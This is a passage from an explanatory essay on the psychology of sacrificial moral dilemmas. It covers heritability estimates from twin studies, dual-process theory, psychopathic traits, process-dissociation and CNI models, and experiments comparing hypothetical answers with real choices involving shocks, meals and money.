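Subtracting one line from the other leaves ½ × genes = 0.22, so genes account for 0.44 of the variation. This is the heritability, the share of the differences within a given population statistically attributable to genetic differences. The shared environment accounts for 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06. The remaining 0.50 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, which researchers call the non-shared environment.

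Non-shared environment includes response noise as well as the separate friends, teachers and accidents that the name suggests. If Tom had an identical twin who skimmed the switch story and missed the man on the side track, their disagreement would count as non-shared environment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's test-retest correlation of 0.66 allows a rough estimate of this noise. If 0.66 of the variation in a single rating is repeatable and the other 0.34 is noise, the invented figures divide as follows.

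| Source of the differences | Share of all variation | Share of repeatable variation |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Shared environment | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Non-shared environment, without noise | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Response noise | 0.34 | |

Genes account for 44% of the differences in people's answers on a single day, but for about two-thirds of the differences that would persist a week later (0.44/0.66). The second share could be even higher, because people who remember last week's answer and repeat it raise the test-retest correlation without raising the correlation between twins. If only 55% of the variation is repeatable, genes account for 80% of it (0.44/0.55). A trait can therefore be strongly heritable even if a single question measures it badly.

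Twin estimates are also imprecise. With 300 pairs of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.44 would run from about 0.17 to 0.71, because doubling the difference between the two correlations also doubles its error. Researchers often drop the shared environment from the model when they can't distinguish its effect from zero, which makes the heritability estimate more precise. But they then attribute any small effect of the shared home to genes. In the invented example, estimated heritability would rise to about 0.5.

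#### Where the method can go wrong

The calculation is valid only if identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. This is harder to assume for moral opinions, because identical twins may spend more time together, discuss more of what they read, and persuade each other more than fraternal twins do. If that extra contact produced just 0.05 of their correlation of 0.50, the true heritability would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.28) = 0.34.

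The assumption that fraternal twins share half of the relevant variants can cause an error in the opposite direction. It holds if parents choose each other without regard to the trait. If people tend to marry those who share their moral outlook, and the similarity between spouses is partly genetic, fraternal twins will share more than half. Suppose they share 0.6. The difference of 0.22 between the correlations then reflects only 0.4 of the genetic influence, so the heritability is 0.22/0.4, or 0.55.

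Genes and upbringing can also interact. A critic of twin studies in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* gives the example of a peanut allergy that develops only in children who have a certain mutation and grow up in a certain kind of home. Identical twins share the mutation and the home, so either both have the allergy or neither does. Fraternal twins share the home but often not the mutation, so their correlation is about half as large. The standard calculation then gives a heritability of 100 per cent, even though parents could prevent the allergy by changing what they feed their children. Similarly, perhaps some children are born more sensitive to scolding and become averse to harming people only if their parents scold them for it.

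DNA studies often give much lower heritability estimates than twin studies. A genome-wide association study looks for links between a trait and very large numbers of genetic variants in unrelated people. *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the dispute, cites the geneticist Sasha Gusev, who points out that twin studies estimated the heritability of teacher-reported ADHD at 69 per cent, while genome-wide association estimated it at 5 per cent. Part of such a gap arises because association studies miss rare variants and very small effects, and part may arise because twin studies attribute too much to genes. The two sides disagree about how much of the gap each explains. A twin estimate for moral judgment is therefore safer as evidence that genes have some influence than as a measure of how much.

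Some of the argument is about free will. Damien Morris has argued that selective theories of free will drive unwarranted opposition to behavioural genetics, and Visscher (2026) defends the field in a commentary on Morris's papers. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer has proposed that the non-shared environment in twin studies could measure how much agency people have over a trait. In the table above, two-thirds of the non-shared environment for trolley answers is response noise, so his measure would count errors such as Tom's misreadings as agency.

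### Twin studies of moral outlook

Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, tested whether the concerns in moral foundations theory are heritable. They asked Australian twins about the five foundations in about 2008 and again in about 2010. They found little evidence of heritability, and people's scores changed substantially between the two surveys. In a University of Nebraska–Lincoln news article about the research, *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*, Kevin Smith suggested that moral intuitions come from people's social environment and individual experiences, not from evolution.

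The last step doesn't follow, because twin studies detect only inherited differences. Evolution could still have given everyone the same foundations.

Haidt thought the study had not even shown that heritability was low. In his journal review, later published as *Are moral foundations heritable?* (Haidt, 2016), he objected that the first-round questionnaire had only two questions per foundation. Three of the ten questions had performed so badly in his own research that he had left them out of the standard version. In answers from 28,596 people, he found that the ten questions had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the 20-question version and 0.74 for the 30-question one. He said that comparing such scores with a good measure of political ideology was like comparing his eight-year-old son's drawings of one mountain, made two years apart, with photographs of another, because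 the drawings would make the first mountain seem to have changed shape.

Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that they correlated with longer ones at 0.73 to 0.88. Haidt replied that the longer scales included the short scales' questions. When he filled four columns with random digits, the average of two columns correlated with the average of all four at 0.74.

His objection is stronger against the claim that people's foundations change over time than against the heritability result, because a first measurement that is half noise makes people's foundations appear to change even when they don't. If a foundation's true heritability were 0.44, a scale with a reliability of 0.53 should still show about 0.23, and the second round used the better 20-question version. Smith and his colleague Peter Hatemi later reanalysed both rounds and deliberately made choices that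 favoured a genetic effect, such as removing questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical ones. Their heritability estimates were at most 0.14 for the ten questions and 0.24 for the twenty. Dividing these by Haidt's reliabilities gives about 0.26 and 0.34, which would not be trivial, but models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well. Noise may explain why Smith and colleagues found so little heritability, but these data don't show that genes influence the foundations.

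Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a more positive conclusion from two twin studies with a total of 2,020 people. They estimated heritability at 49 per cent for the concerns that protect individuals (care and fairness) and 66 per cent for those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Their statistical model estimates what several scales have in common, which removes much of the noise in each. Their estimates are therefore more like the 0.67 in the table above than the 0.44, and comparing them directly with Smith and Hatemi's 0.24 would exaggerate the disagreement. Zakharin and Bates also used shortened questionnaires.

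Sacrificial dilemmas have given clearer results. Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, report consistent and statistically significant heritability for answers to moral dilemmas. They had reported little heritability for the moral foundations, which makes it less likely that they were looking for genetic effects everywhere.

The most specific figures come from Timothy Bates's *Genetic origins of Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy*, as reported by Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*. Bates analysed answers from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia to a questionnaire that separately measures impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone) and instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people for the sake of others). Heritability was 58 per cent for impartial beneficence, 42 per cent for instrumental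 harm and 52 per cent for the two together. Growing up in the same home seemed to make little difference to either. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent, so a person who inherits a tendency towards one isn't especially likely to inherit the other. This supports Kahane and colleagues' objection to calling both "utilitarian".

Results like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up their answers entirely on the spot. If Tom's answer depended only on the film he saw last night, an identical twin who had stayed at home would be no more likely than a stranger to agree with him. The results are consistent with a less extreme version of the idea, in which people form each answer on the spot but draw on lasting traits that genes influence, such as how upsetting they find violence.

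The twin figures are much less informative about double effect. Bates's questionnaire adds together answers about harm as a means, such as torture, and harm as a side effect, such as collateral damage, so two people could get the same score while differing completely over the distinction. To find out whether sensitivity to the distinction is heritable, researchers would have to compare twins on the gap between their ratings of matched stories, like the two about the tree and the boulder. Such gaps are noisy. If each rating has a reliability of 0.66 and the two ratings correlate at 0.40, the reliability of the gap is (0.66 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.43. If the repeatable part of the gap were 60 per cent heritable, the measured heritability for a single pair of stories would then be only 0.26. Researchers would need to average the gap over many pairs of stories, as Marsh and colleagues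 did, and recruit far more people.

### What heritability leaves open

A heritable trait can still change. Short sight is strongly heritable, but glasses correct it. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that approval of footbridge-like sacrifices has risen in recent decades, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. Something in people's surroundings must have raised the average, even if genes still help explain who is above or below it.

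Heritability also describes a population, and it can change even if no one's genes do. If all Australian children received the same moral education, their environments would differ less, and genes would account for a larger share of the remaining differences in their moral judgments. Bates's 42 per cent also can't explain why Americans approve of sacrifice more often than Japanese people do, because genes could account for much of the variation within each country while culture accounted for all of the difference between them.

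The genetic influence behind the 42 per cent heritability is probably spread over a great many variants, most of which affect moral judgment only indirectly. The figure does not imply that any single gene makes people willing to push someone off a footbridge. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would lower reading scores there, and a twin study would count this as a genetic influence on reading. Similarly, a variant that made people impatient readers might affect their answers to the blocked loop dilemma by making them miss the mention of the heavy object on the track.

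Genetic studies can't settle whether Ruth or Tom is right about the switch. The essay *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* argues that the science of morality cannot show utilitarianism to be correct but can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against it. Heritability alone can't do even that, because it measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, and so applies to Ruth's willingness to sacrifice the workman as much as to Tom's reluctance. Anyone who dismissed his view as a product of his genes would have to dismiss hers too. Talent for arithmetic is also partly heritable, but that is no reason to doubt a correct sum. To discredit Tom's reluctance, a critic would have to show that the disposition he inherited responds to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the killer uses his own muscles.

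## What psychological differences lie behind the answers

Someone who inherits a reluctance to throw the switch might have a strong aversion to harming the workman or only a weak concern for the other five, and would say no in either case. A yes is just as ambiguous. In the invented sum, Ruth's concern for the net four lives saved was 4 and her aversion to killing the workman was 3, so her leaning towards throwing the switch was 1. Suppose Max has a quarter of her concern for each life and no aversion to killing the workman. His leaning is also 1 (0.25 × 4 − 0), so he gives the same answer.

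### Feeling and calculation

The best-known explanation for these answers is the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, who also led the research on personal force. He argues that automatic emotional reactions lead people to reject the push, while slower, deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits leads them to accept it. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, by Greene and Lucius Caviola, states the theory more precisely. People attach bad feelings to types of action, such as shoving, that have usually turned out badly, and these feelings arise whether or not the action would do good this time. Deliberate reasoning uses a mental model of causes and effects to predict what the action will do in this case.

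Caviola and Greene think much of the strongest evidence comes from patients. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, often do well on intelligence tests but can't use their emotions when making decisions. They approve of the push unusually often, as do people with frontotemporal dementia. Patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala, who have trouble reasoning towards a goal, give fewer utilitarian answers than other people.

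The patients with emotional deficits show that feeling restrains people from pushing. They are less informative about whether reasoning makes healthy people more willing to push, because someone without that restraint could approve of pushing without reasoning any better than anyone else. Researchers have tested the role of reasoning by hurrying people, distracting them or keeping them short of sleep, which should reduce utilitarian answers if those answers depend on reasoning. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) cites 12 papers that found the predicted reduction and 10 that did not, including one by Greene himself.

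### Psychopathic traits

Psychopathy involves callousness, deceit and a lack of remorse. Even people who are not psychopaths have these traits to different degrees, which questionnaires can measure. In 2011, the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported that people with more of these traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This result casts doubt on treating such answers as a sign of utilitarian values, since utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody.

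Psychopathic traits are only weakly linked to utilitarian answers, however. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a later meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports a correlation of 0.12 between psychopathic traits and utilitarian answers in a Chinese sample. If both follow a bell curve, about 12 per cent of the more utilitarian half of the population would be in the top tenth for psychopathic traits, compared with 10 per cent if the two were unrelated. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from one utilitarian answer that somebody is callous.

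Researchers also disagree about which psychopathic traits matter. Primary psychopathy combines callousness with low anxiety, while secondary psychopathy is more impulsive and anxious. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits* found that only primary traits predicted utilitarian answers. But *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* cites some studies that linked utilitarian answers only to secondary traits. In the Chinese sample, the two kinds of traits had almost the same correlation with these answers (0.09 for primary and 0.11 for secondary).

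Low empathy may partly explain why some people approve of sacrificing one person to save others. In *Turning off the empathy switch*, people who felt less empathic concern while reading the dilemmas chose the sacrifice more often. People who felt more personal distress also chose it more often, which suggests that some of those who approve are upset by the dilemmas.

People who approve of the sacrifice don't seem to be especially concerned about the general good. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between people's answers to footbridge-like dilemmas and their utilitarian beliefs about real-world questions. Those real-world beliefs did correlate with how much money people said they would give to charity (0.49).

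### Separating two tendencies

Max and Ruth would respond differently to a story in which the harm does no good. Suppose turning the trolley would kill the workman and save only an empty wagon. One life is lost and none saved, so Ruth's leaning is −1 − 3 = −4, while Max's is −0.25. The gloomy mood moved Tom's leaning by 0.3 and changed his answer, so an equally strong mood in the other direction would make Max say yes.

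Process dissociation is based on this idea. Researchers give people some dilemmas in which the harm brings a net benefit and others in which it doesn't, and record how often they reject the harm in each kind. They then estimate two numbers. U is the probability that the person's answer follows the outcomes, and D is the probability that the person rejects the harm when the outcomes have not decided the answer. If neither happens, the person accepts the harm.

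When the harm brings no net benefit, both tendencies lead to rejection:

rate of rejection = U + (1 − U)D

When the harm does bring a net benefit, only D leads to rejection:

rate of rejection = (1 − U)D

Suppose someone rejects 80 per cent of the harms that bring no net benefit and 50 per cent of those that do. Subtracting one equation from the other gives U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Then D = 0.50/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. The table adds invented rates for Ruth and Max, who give the same number of utilitarian answers.

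| | Rejects harm without net benefit | Rejects harm with net benefit | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ruth | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Max | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Ruth and Max both accept 60 per cent of the beneficial sacrifices, but Ruth accepts almost no pointless harms, while Max accepts half of them. A study that used only dilemmas with beneficial sacrifices would not show this difference.

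The estimates of D assume that aversion to harm affects people's answers only when the outcomes haven't already determined them. If the aversion came first, D would be the rate at which people reject beneficial harm. Ruth and Max would then have the same D, 0.40, with U at about 0.92 for her and 0.17 for him. Ruth responds more to outcomes than Max under either assumption, but whether she is also more averse to harm depends on the order. Both versions fit the two rates perfectly, so the rates don't determine which is right.

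Estimates for a single person are also imprecise. With ten dilemmas of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the U of 0.30 would run from about −0.10 to 0.70. The method is therefore better suited to comparing large groups than to classifying individuals.

### Norms, consequences and doing nothing

In most of these dilemmas, refusing to harm also means doing nothing. Someone who dislikes intervening in anything will therefore have a high D, even if harm doesn't bother them much. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) gives the example of a man who is about to fall off the footbridge in front of the trolley. His body would stop it, but you could grab his arm and save him. Someone who objects to sacrificing him should grab his arm, while someone who just prefers inaction will let him fall.

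The CNI model deals with this by estimating three tendencies: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one example, a hospital director must decide what to do about a student with a contagious virus and a weak immune system. In two versions, the director could give the student a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless she leaves quarantine for treatment at home, which might spread it. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only severe stomach cramps in the other.

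In the model, a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm (don't kill her, or do save her) with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The last column uses C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60.

| Version | Probability of doing nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal drug, deadly virus | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.56 |
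| Fatal drug, stomach cramps | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.86 |
| Leaving quarantine, stomach cramps | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.21 |
| Leaving quarantine, deadly virus | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.51 |

Changing how dangerous the virus is moves the probability by 0.30 in both pairs, and this gap is C. The model requires the gap to be the same in both pairs, so unlike process dissociation it can fail to fit the data. Gawronski and Ng, who reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants, report that it has fitted adequately in all but a few studies.

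Across these studies, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15), and they had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (−0.16). They give more utilitarian answers to trolley cases without caring more about the number of people saved. Careless answering could produce part of this pattern, because someone who skims the stories will miss the differences between versions and appear less sensitive to both consequences and norms. But it would not easily explain why the correlation with norms is three times as large as the one with consequences.

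The wording of the question also affects how people judge. When researchers ask people what they would do rather than what is acceptable, people are less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.15) and have a stronger preference for inaction (0.22). In an ordinary trolley case, these differences push the answer in opposite directions and can cancel out, so the two questions can produce the same approval rate for different reasons.

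Answers to the switch and footbridge cases also seem to depend on different tendencies. In data from 702 people in Poland, sensitivity to consequences (C) predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to the footbridge case, while sensitivity to moral norms (N) predicted footbridge answers better. A preference for inaction predicted answers only in the footbridge case. Someone who approves of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man may therefore be responding to the norm against killing, to a dislike of intervening, or to both.

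The tendencies are fairly stable. Among 195 American online workers, scores a month apart correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. Both correlations are higher than the average of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas, as we would expect from scores based on many answers. The correlation for I was only 0.41, partly because the answers behind it were less consistent with one another.

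Critics of the model object that participants often disagree with the researchers about which norm applies and whether the benefits outweigh the costs. For instance, someone might keep the student in hospital because he thinks the relevant norm is to obey quarantine. Under the model, this would count as a failure to follow the norm of saving her. Gawronski and his colleagues reply that C, N and I describe patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them. This defends the model as a description, but it also means that a low N doesn't establish that a person ignores moral norms, since he may follow different ones.

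### Harming for the greater good and caring about everyone

Process dissociation and the CNI model give little information about whether a person would give up anything for strangers. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire by Kahane and colleagues, covers this with general statements. The researchers started with 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers review them, and gave 960 people online a revised set of 77. The final scale has nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

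Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence. Besides the one about giving up a leg, they include that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and that keeping money we don't need is wrong if it could help others a great deal. The other four measure instrumental harm. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would produce the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

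Scores on the two parts correlated at only 0.04 in this sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people, so one score barely helps predict the other. In the second sample, the two scores also correlated differently with other traits and attitudes.

| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
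| Primary psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |

*Impartial Beneficence* (Everett, 2023) describes people who score high on impartial beneficence as less psychopathic than others. The table doesn't support this, because the correlation with psychopathy is 0.09, which is slightly positive and too small to distinguish from zero. The links with empathic concern are much clearer. People who feel more for others tend to accept larger sacrifices of their own but are slightly less willing to sacrifice anyone else.

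Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.75. Utilitarian theory requires both attitudes, so people who accept or reject the whole theory should score high or low on both. However, the researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, and a sample with many people at the extremes will show a higher correlation than a random sample of philosophers.

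Sacrificial dilemmas measure more than instrumental harm. As expected, people who scored higher on instrumental harm judged the sacrifice less wrong (a correlation of 0.32 with leniency). But so did people who scored higher on impartial beneficence (0.21), and the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant. Kahane and colleagues found this puzzling, since their earlier work had found no such link with impartial beneficence. Some people who approve of the push may be motivated by concern for the five people it would save.

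Another difficulty is that neither part of the scale was reliably linked to C when Gawronski and Ng pooled six studies. People who agreed with statements about harming some to help more were much less sensitive to norms (−0.44), but hardly more likely to change their answers when the balance of costs and benefits changed (0.06). Apparently, people can agree that the greater good can justify harm without checking whether a particular harm serves it.

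### Does reasoning favour the sacrifice?

Psychologists often measure reasoning style with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

People who do better on reasoning questions might approve of the sacrifice because they are better at weighing lives, or because reasoning reduces their aversion to causing harm. Patil and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in eight studies with 4,204 participants, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measurements of brain anatomy. Better or more habitual reasoners gave more utilitarian answers, but they were no less averse to causing harm. Greene's theory predicts this result because it treats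 the two processes as independent.

Gawronski and Ng's pooled results fit the theory less well. People who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to both consequences (0.08) and norms (0.12). This doesn't directly contradict the finding about D, because D covers only refusals to harm, while N also covers stepping in to save someone. Still, if rejecting the sacrifice were purely an emotional reaction, reflection should not strengthen the tendency to follow norms. In three British studies, people who were told to think about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms, however long they took, so some people evidently arrive at the rule against killing by reasoning.

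Both correlations are tiny. Reflection accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in sensitivity to consequences (0.08² = 0.0064) and about 1.4 per cent of the variation in sensitivity to norms. Kahane and colleagues found no link between either part of their scale and how much people enjoy thinking, though people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes people more willing to sacrifice themselves. Everett reports three experiments in which people who followed their gut feelings endorsed instrumental harm less than people who deliberated, but endorsed impartial beneficence just as much. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, applied process dissociation to dilemmas about sacrificing oneself and about sacrificing someone else. Across four studies with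 1,418 people, those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more utilitarian in both kinds of dilemma. Telling people to rely on reason had the same effect. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Simpson's method isolates how far people respond to the balance of benefits and harms, whereas someone can endorse impartial beneficence, for example by agreeing that we ought to give away a kidney, out of general kindness and without comparing outcomes.

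Greene's theory is therefore better at explaining why some people reject the push than why others accept it. The results from patients clearly show that emotion matters. But reasoning has only a small effect in healthy people, and it doesn't always make them more likely to accept the sacrifice.

### Men and women

Men are more likely than women to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. On the Oxford scale, men averaged 3.48 for instrumental harm and women 3.21, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman only about 56 per cent of the time. Men and women did not differ detectably on impartial beneficence.

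The CNI model suggests that the gender difference has little to do with concern for the greater number. In Gawronski and Ng's pooled results, women were more sensitive to norms than men (0.50) and preferred inaction more (0.27), but there was no reliable difference in sensitivity to consequences (0.08). The figure for norms is much larger than the small gap on the Oxford scale, but it comes from only four samples and its confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.76, so the true difference could be modest.

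### What one yes can tell us

In the Chinese sample, the share of a person's answers that were utilitarian correlated at −0.76 with D and 0.53 with U. Some correlation is inevitable because researchers calculate D and U partly from the same answers. But the figures suggest that an ordinary set of dilemmas measures reluctance to harm at least as much as responsiveness to outcomes. A single dilemma is even less informative, because about one answer in seven reverses within a week.

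We also can't assume that someone who accepts harm for the greater good cares equally about everyone. Kahane and colleagues classed 97 of the 282 people in their second sample as high on instrumental harm. Of those 97, 50 were also high on impartial beneficence and 47 were low. If all we know about Max is that he is one of the 97, our guess about whether he shares Ruth's concern for strangers will be little better than chance.

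## Do answers to dilemmas predict what people do?

We might learn more about Max by watching what he does when someone is really about to get hurt. A person's actions and judgments are both evidence of their values, and we can be more confident when the two agree. Researchers can't run the switch case with real workmen, so they have used electric shocks, meals and money instead.

### Are the stories too strange?

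Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, call trolley stories "amusing rather than sobering" and worry that people don't think about such fanciful situations the way they think about other moral problems. Their objection concerns three kinds of realism. As *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* explains, a study lacks experimental realism if people don't find the situation engaging or take it seriously, and mundane realism if the situation is unlike everyday life. Psychological realism depends on whether people use the same mental processes in the study as they would outside it. Someone who laughs at the heavy man on the footbridge may be treating the story as a riddle, and his answer may have little to do with how he feels about killing.

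Defenders reply that the stories are artificial on purpose. Bartels (2008) notes that philosophers use dilemmas to distil real problems into their "essential" features. Doctors with too few ventilators also have to choose who lives, but their patients differ in age, illness and chances of recovery, and any of these could explain the choice. In an invented story, the researcher can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Bauman, McGraw and Warren (2012) objected in an earlier version of their paper that trolley stories usually differ in several ways at once. That is true of the switch and the footbridge but much less true of the loop and the blocked loop.

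In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) argue that researchers use such comparisons to study processes within people, not necessarily differences between them. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that few of us face a trolley-like choice, but we judge the people who do. These are good reasons to study the dilemmas, but they don't show whether Max's answers predict what he would do.

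### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a choice that appeared to be real. In an online questionnaire, 208 students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the sacrifice would be in each of ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, they came to the lab one at a time. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students knew that they could leave at any point with full credit, and one did. In total, 192 students made the choice, and the machine never shocked any mice.

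Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the same set-up and said whether they would press the button. In this hypothetical group, 34 per cent said they would leave the shock to the five mice, but only 16 per cent of those who faced the cages did so. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 29.

Bostyn and colleagues note that this result fits poorly with Greene's theory, because a real animal should arouse more emotion than an imaginary one and so make people less willing to shock it. However, seeing five real mice about to be shocked is also upsetting.

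The ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what the hypothetical group said about the mice, but not what the students who faced the real choice did. Psychopathic traits, empathy, empathy for animals, enjoyment of thinking and moral identity didn't predict the real choice either. The ratings did predict how people felt about the choice. For each extra point of approval in the questionnaire, students reported 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Among those who pressed the button, students who had approved more pressed it sooner.

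### How strong is the evidence against a link?

Each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical group and by 1.35 in the real one. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that this doesn't establish that the two effects differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this and agreed that the study was far too small for such a test.

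They still maintained that they had good evidence of no link in the real group, which they said was large enough to detect a link as strong as 2.14 in 97 per cent of cases. But the published figures imply a confidence interval around 1.35 that runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which suggests that the chance of detecting such a link was closer to 55 per cent. Only about 30 students let the five mice be shocked, so there was little variation for any questionnaire to predict.

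The timing also favoured a stronger link in the hypothetical group, who answered the question about the mice straight after the questionnaire, while the others waited a week or more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that about one answer in seven reverses within a week even when the question is almost identical, so the delay alone would have weakened the link for the others.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, asked whether the students had believed the shocks were real. Only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain no shock would come, but on average the students had been 55 per cent sure of it. Bostyn and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those 12, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable. Even so, many may have chosen what to do just in case the shocks were real.

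### Shocks to people, meals and money

Later experiments used real shocks and human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 people choose whether to let two confederates (people working with the researchers) receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. According to Bostyn's essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, redirecting the shock meant going over to the third confederate, making eye contact and pushing a button attached to that person's shoulder.

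This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The research paper describes the link as moderate, and Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". This is better evidence than the mouse study because it had far more participants and the victims were human. It suggests that answers to dilemmas predict behaviour, but only weakly.

Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second, which is compatible with most people choosing the same option twice. If 79 per cent redirect the shock each time, and each person's two choices are unrelated, only about a third will switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33), because most people will choose the more popular option both times.

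Unlike most reversals on questionnaires, these usually had a reason. People mainly switched to spread the pain fairly, since some confederates had already suffered and others had not. Someone who values fairness could give opposite answers a few minutes apart without changing their values, but a researcher who recorded only the button presses would count this as instability.

An earlier experiment by Colman and colleagues used meals instead of pain. Five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. People were less willing to intervene in the real case than in the hypothetical one, the opposite of the result with mice.

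| Choice | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Careless answers move percentages towards 50. They could explain the hypothetical figure for the mice, but not the hypothetical figures for the meals, which are further from 50 than the real ones. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the kind of harm matters. The experiment paid for the meals, so the children gained no matter what the participants chose, and the loss would happen weeks later on another continent. There may therefore be no general rule about whether real stakes make people more or less willing to sacrifice one for several.

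There is weak evidence that answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict choices about real money years later. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* retested people after four or five years with one-dollar bonuses at stake. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses consistently. But this comparison includes easy cases, in which one track was empty and nobody had to lose a bonus. When both tracks held somebody's bonus, as in a sacrificial dilemma, the difference was only 7 points and not quite statistically significant.

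### Paying to spare someone pain

The widest gap comes from a choice between harming somebody and losing money. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken it, with the full £1 cancelling it. At the end, they could multiply whatever they had left by up to ten. They had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched what they thought was live video of the volunteer's hand reacting. On average, they kept £12.52 of the £20.

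Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict how the two tasks would compare, and 74 per cent expected participants to inflict less harm in the real task than in the imagined one.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the question was asked. The written version asked people whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. The average of £1.53 is what we would get if two of the 26 people kept all their money and the other 24 kept none. In the real task, people could compromise by paying for weaker shocks.

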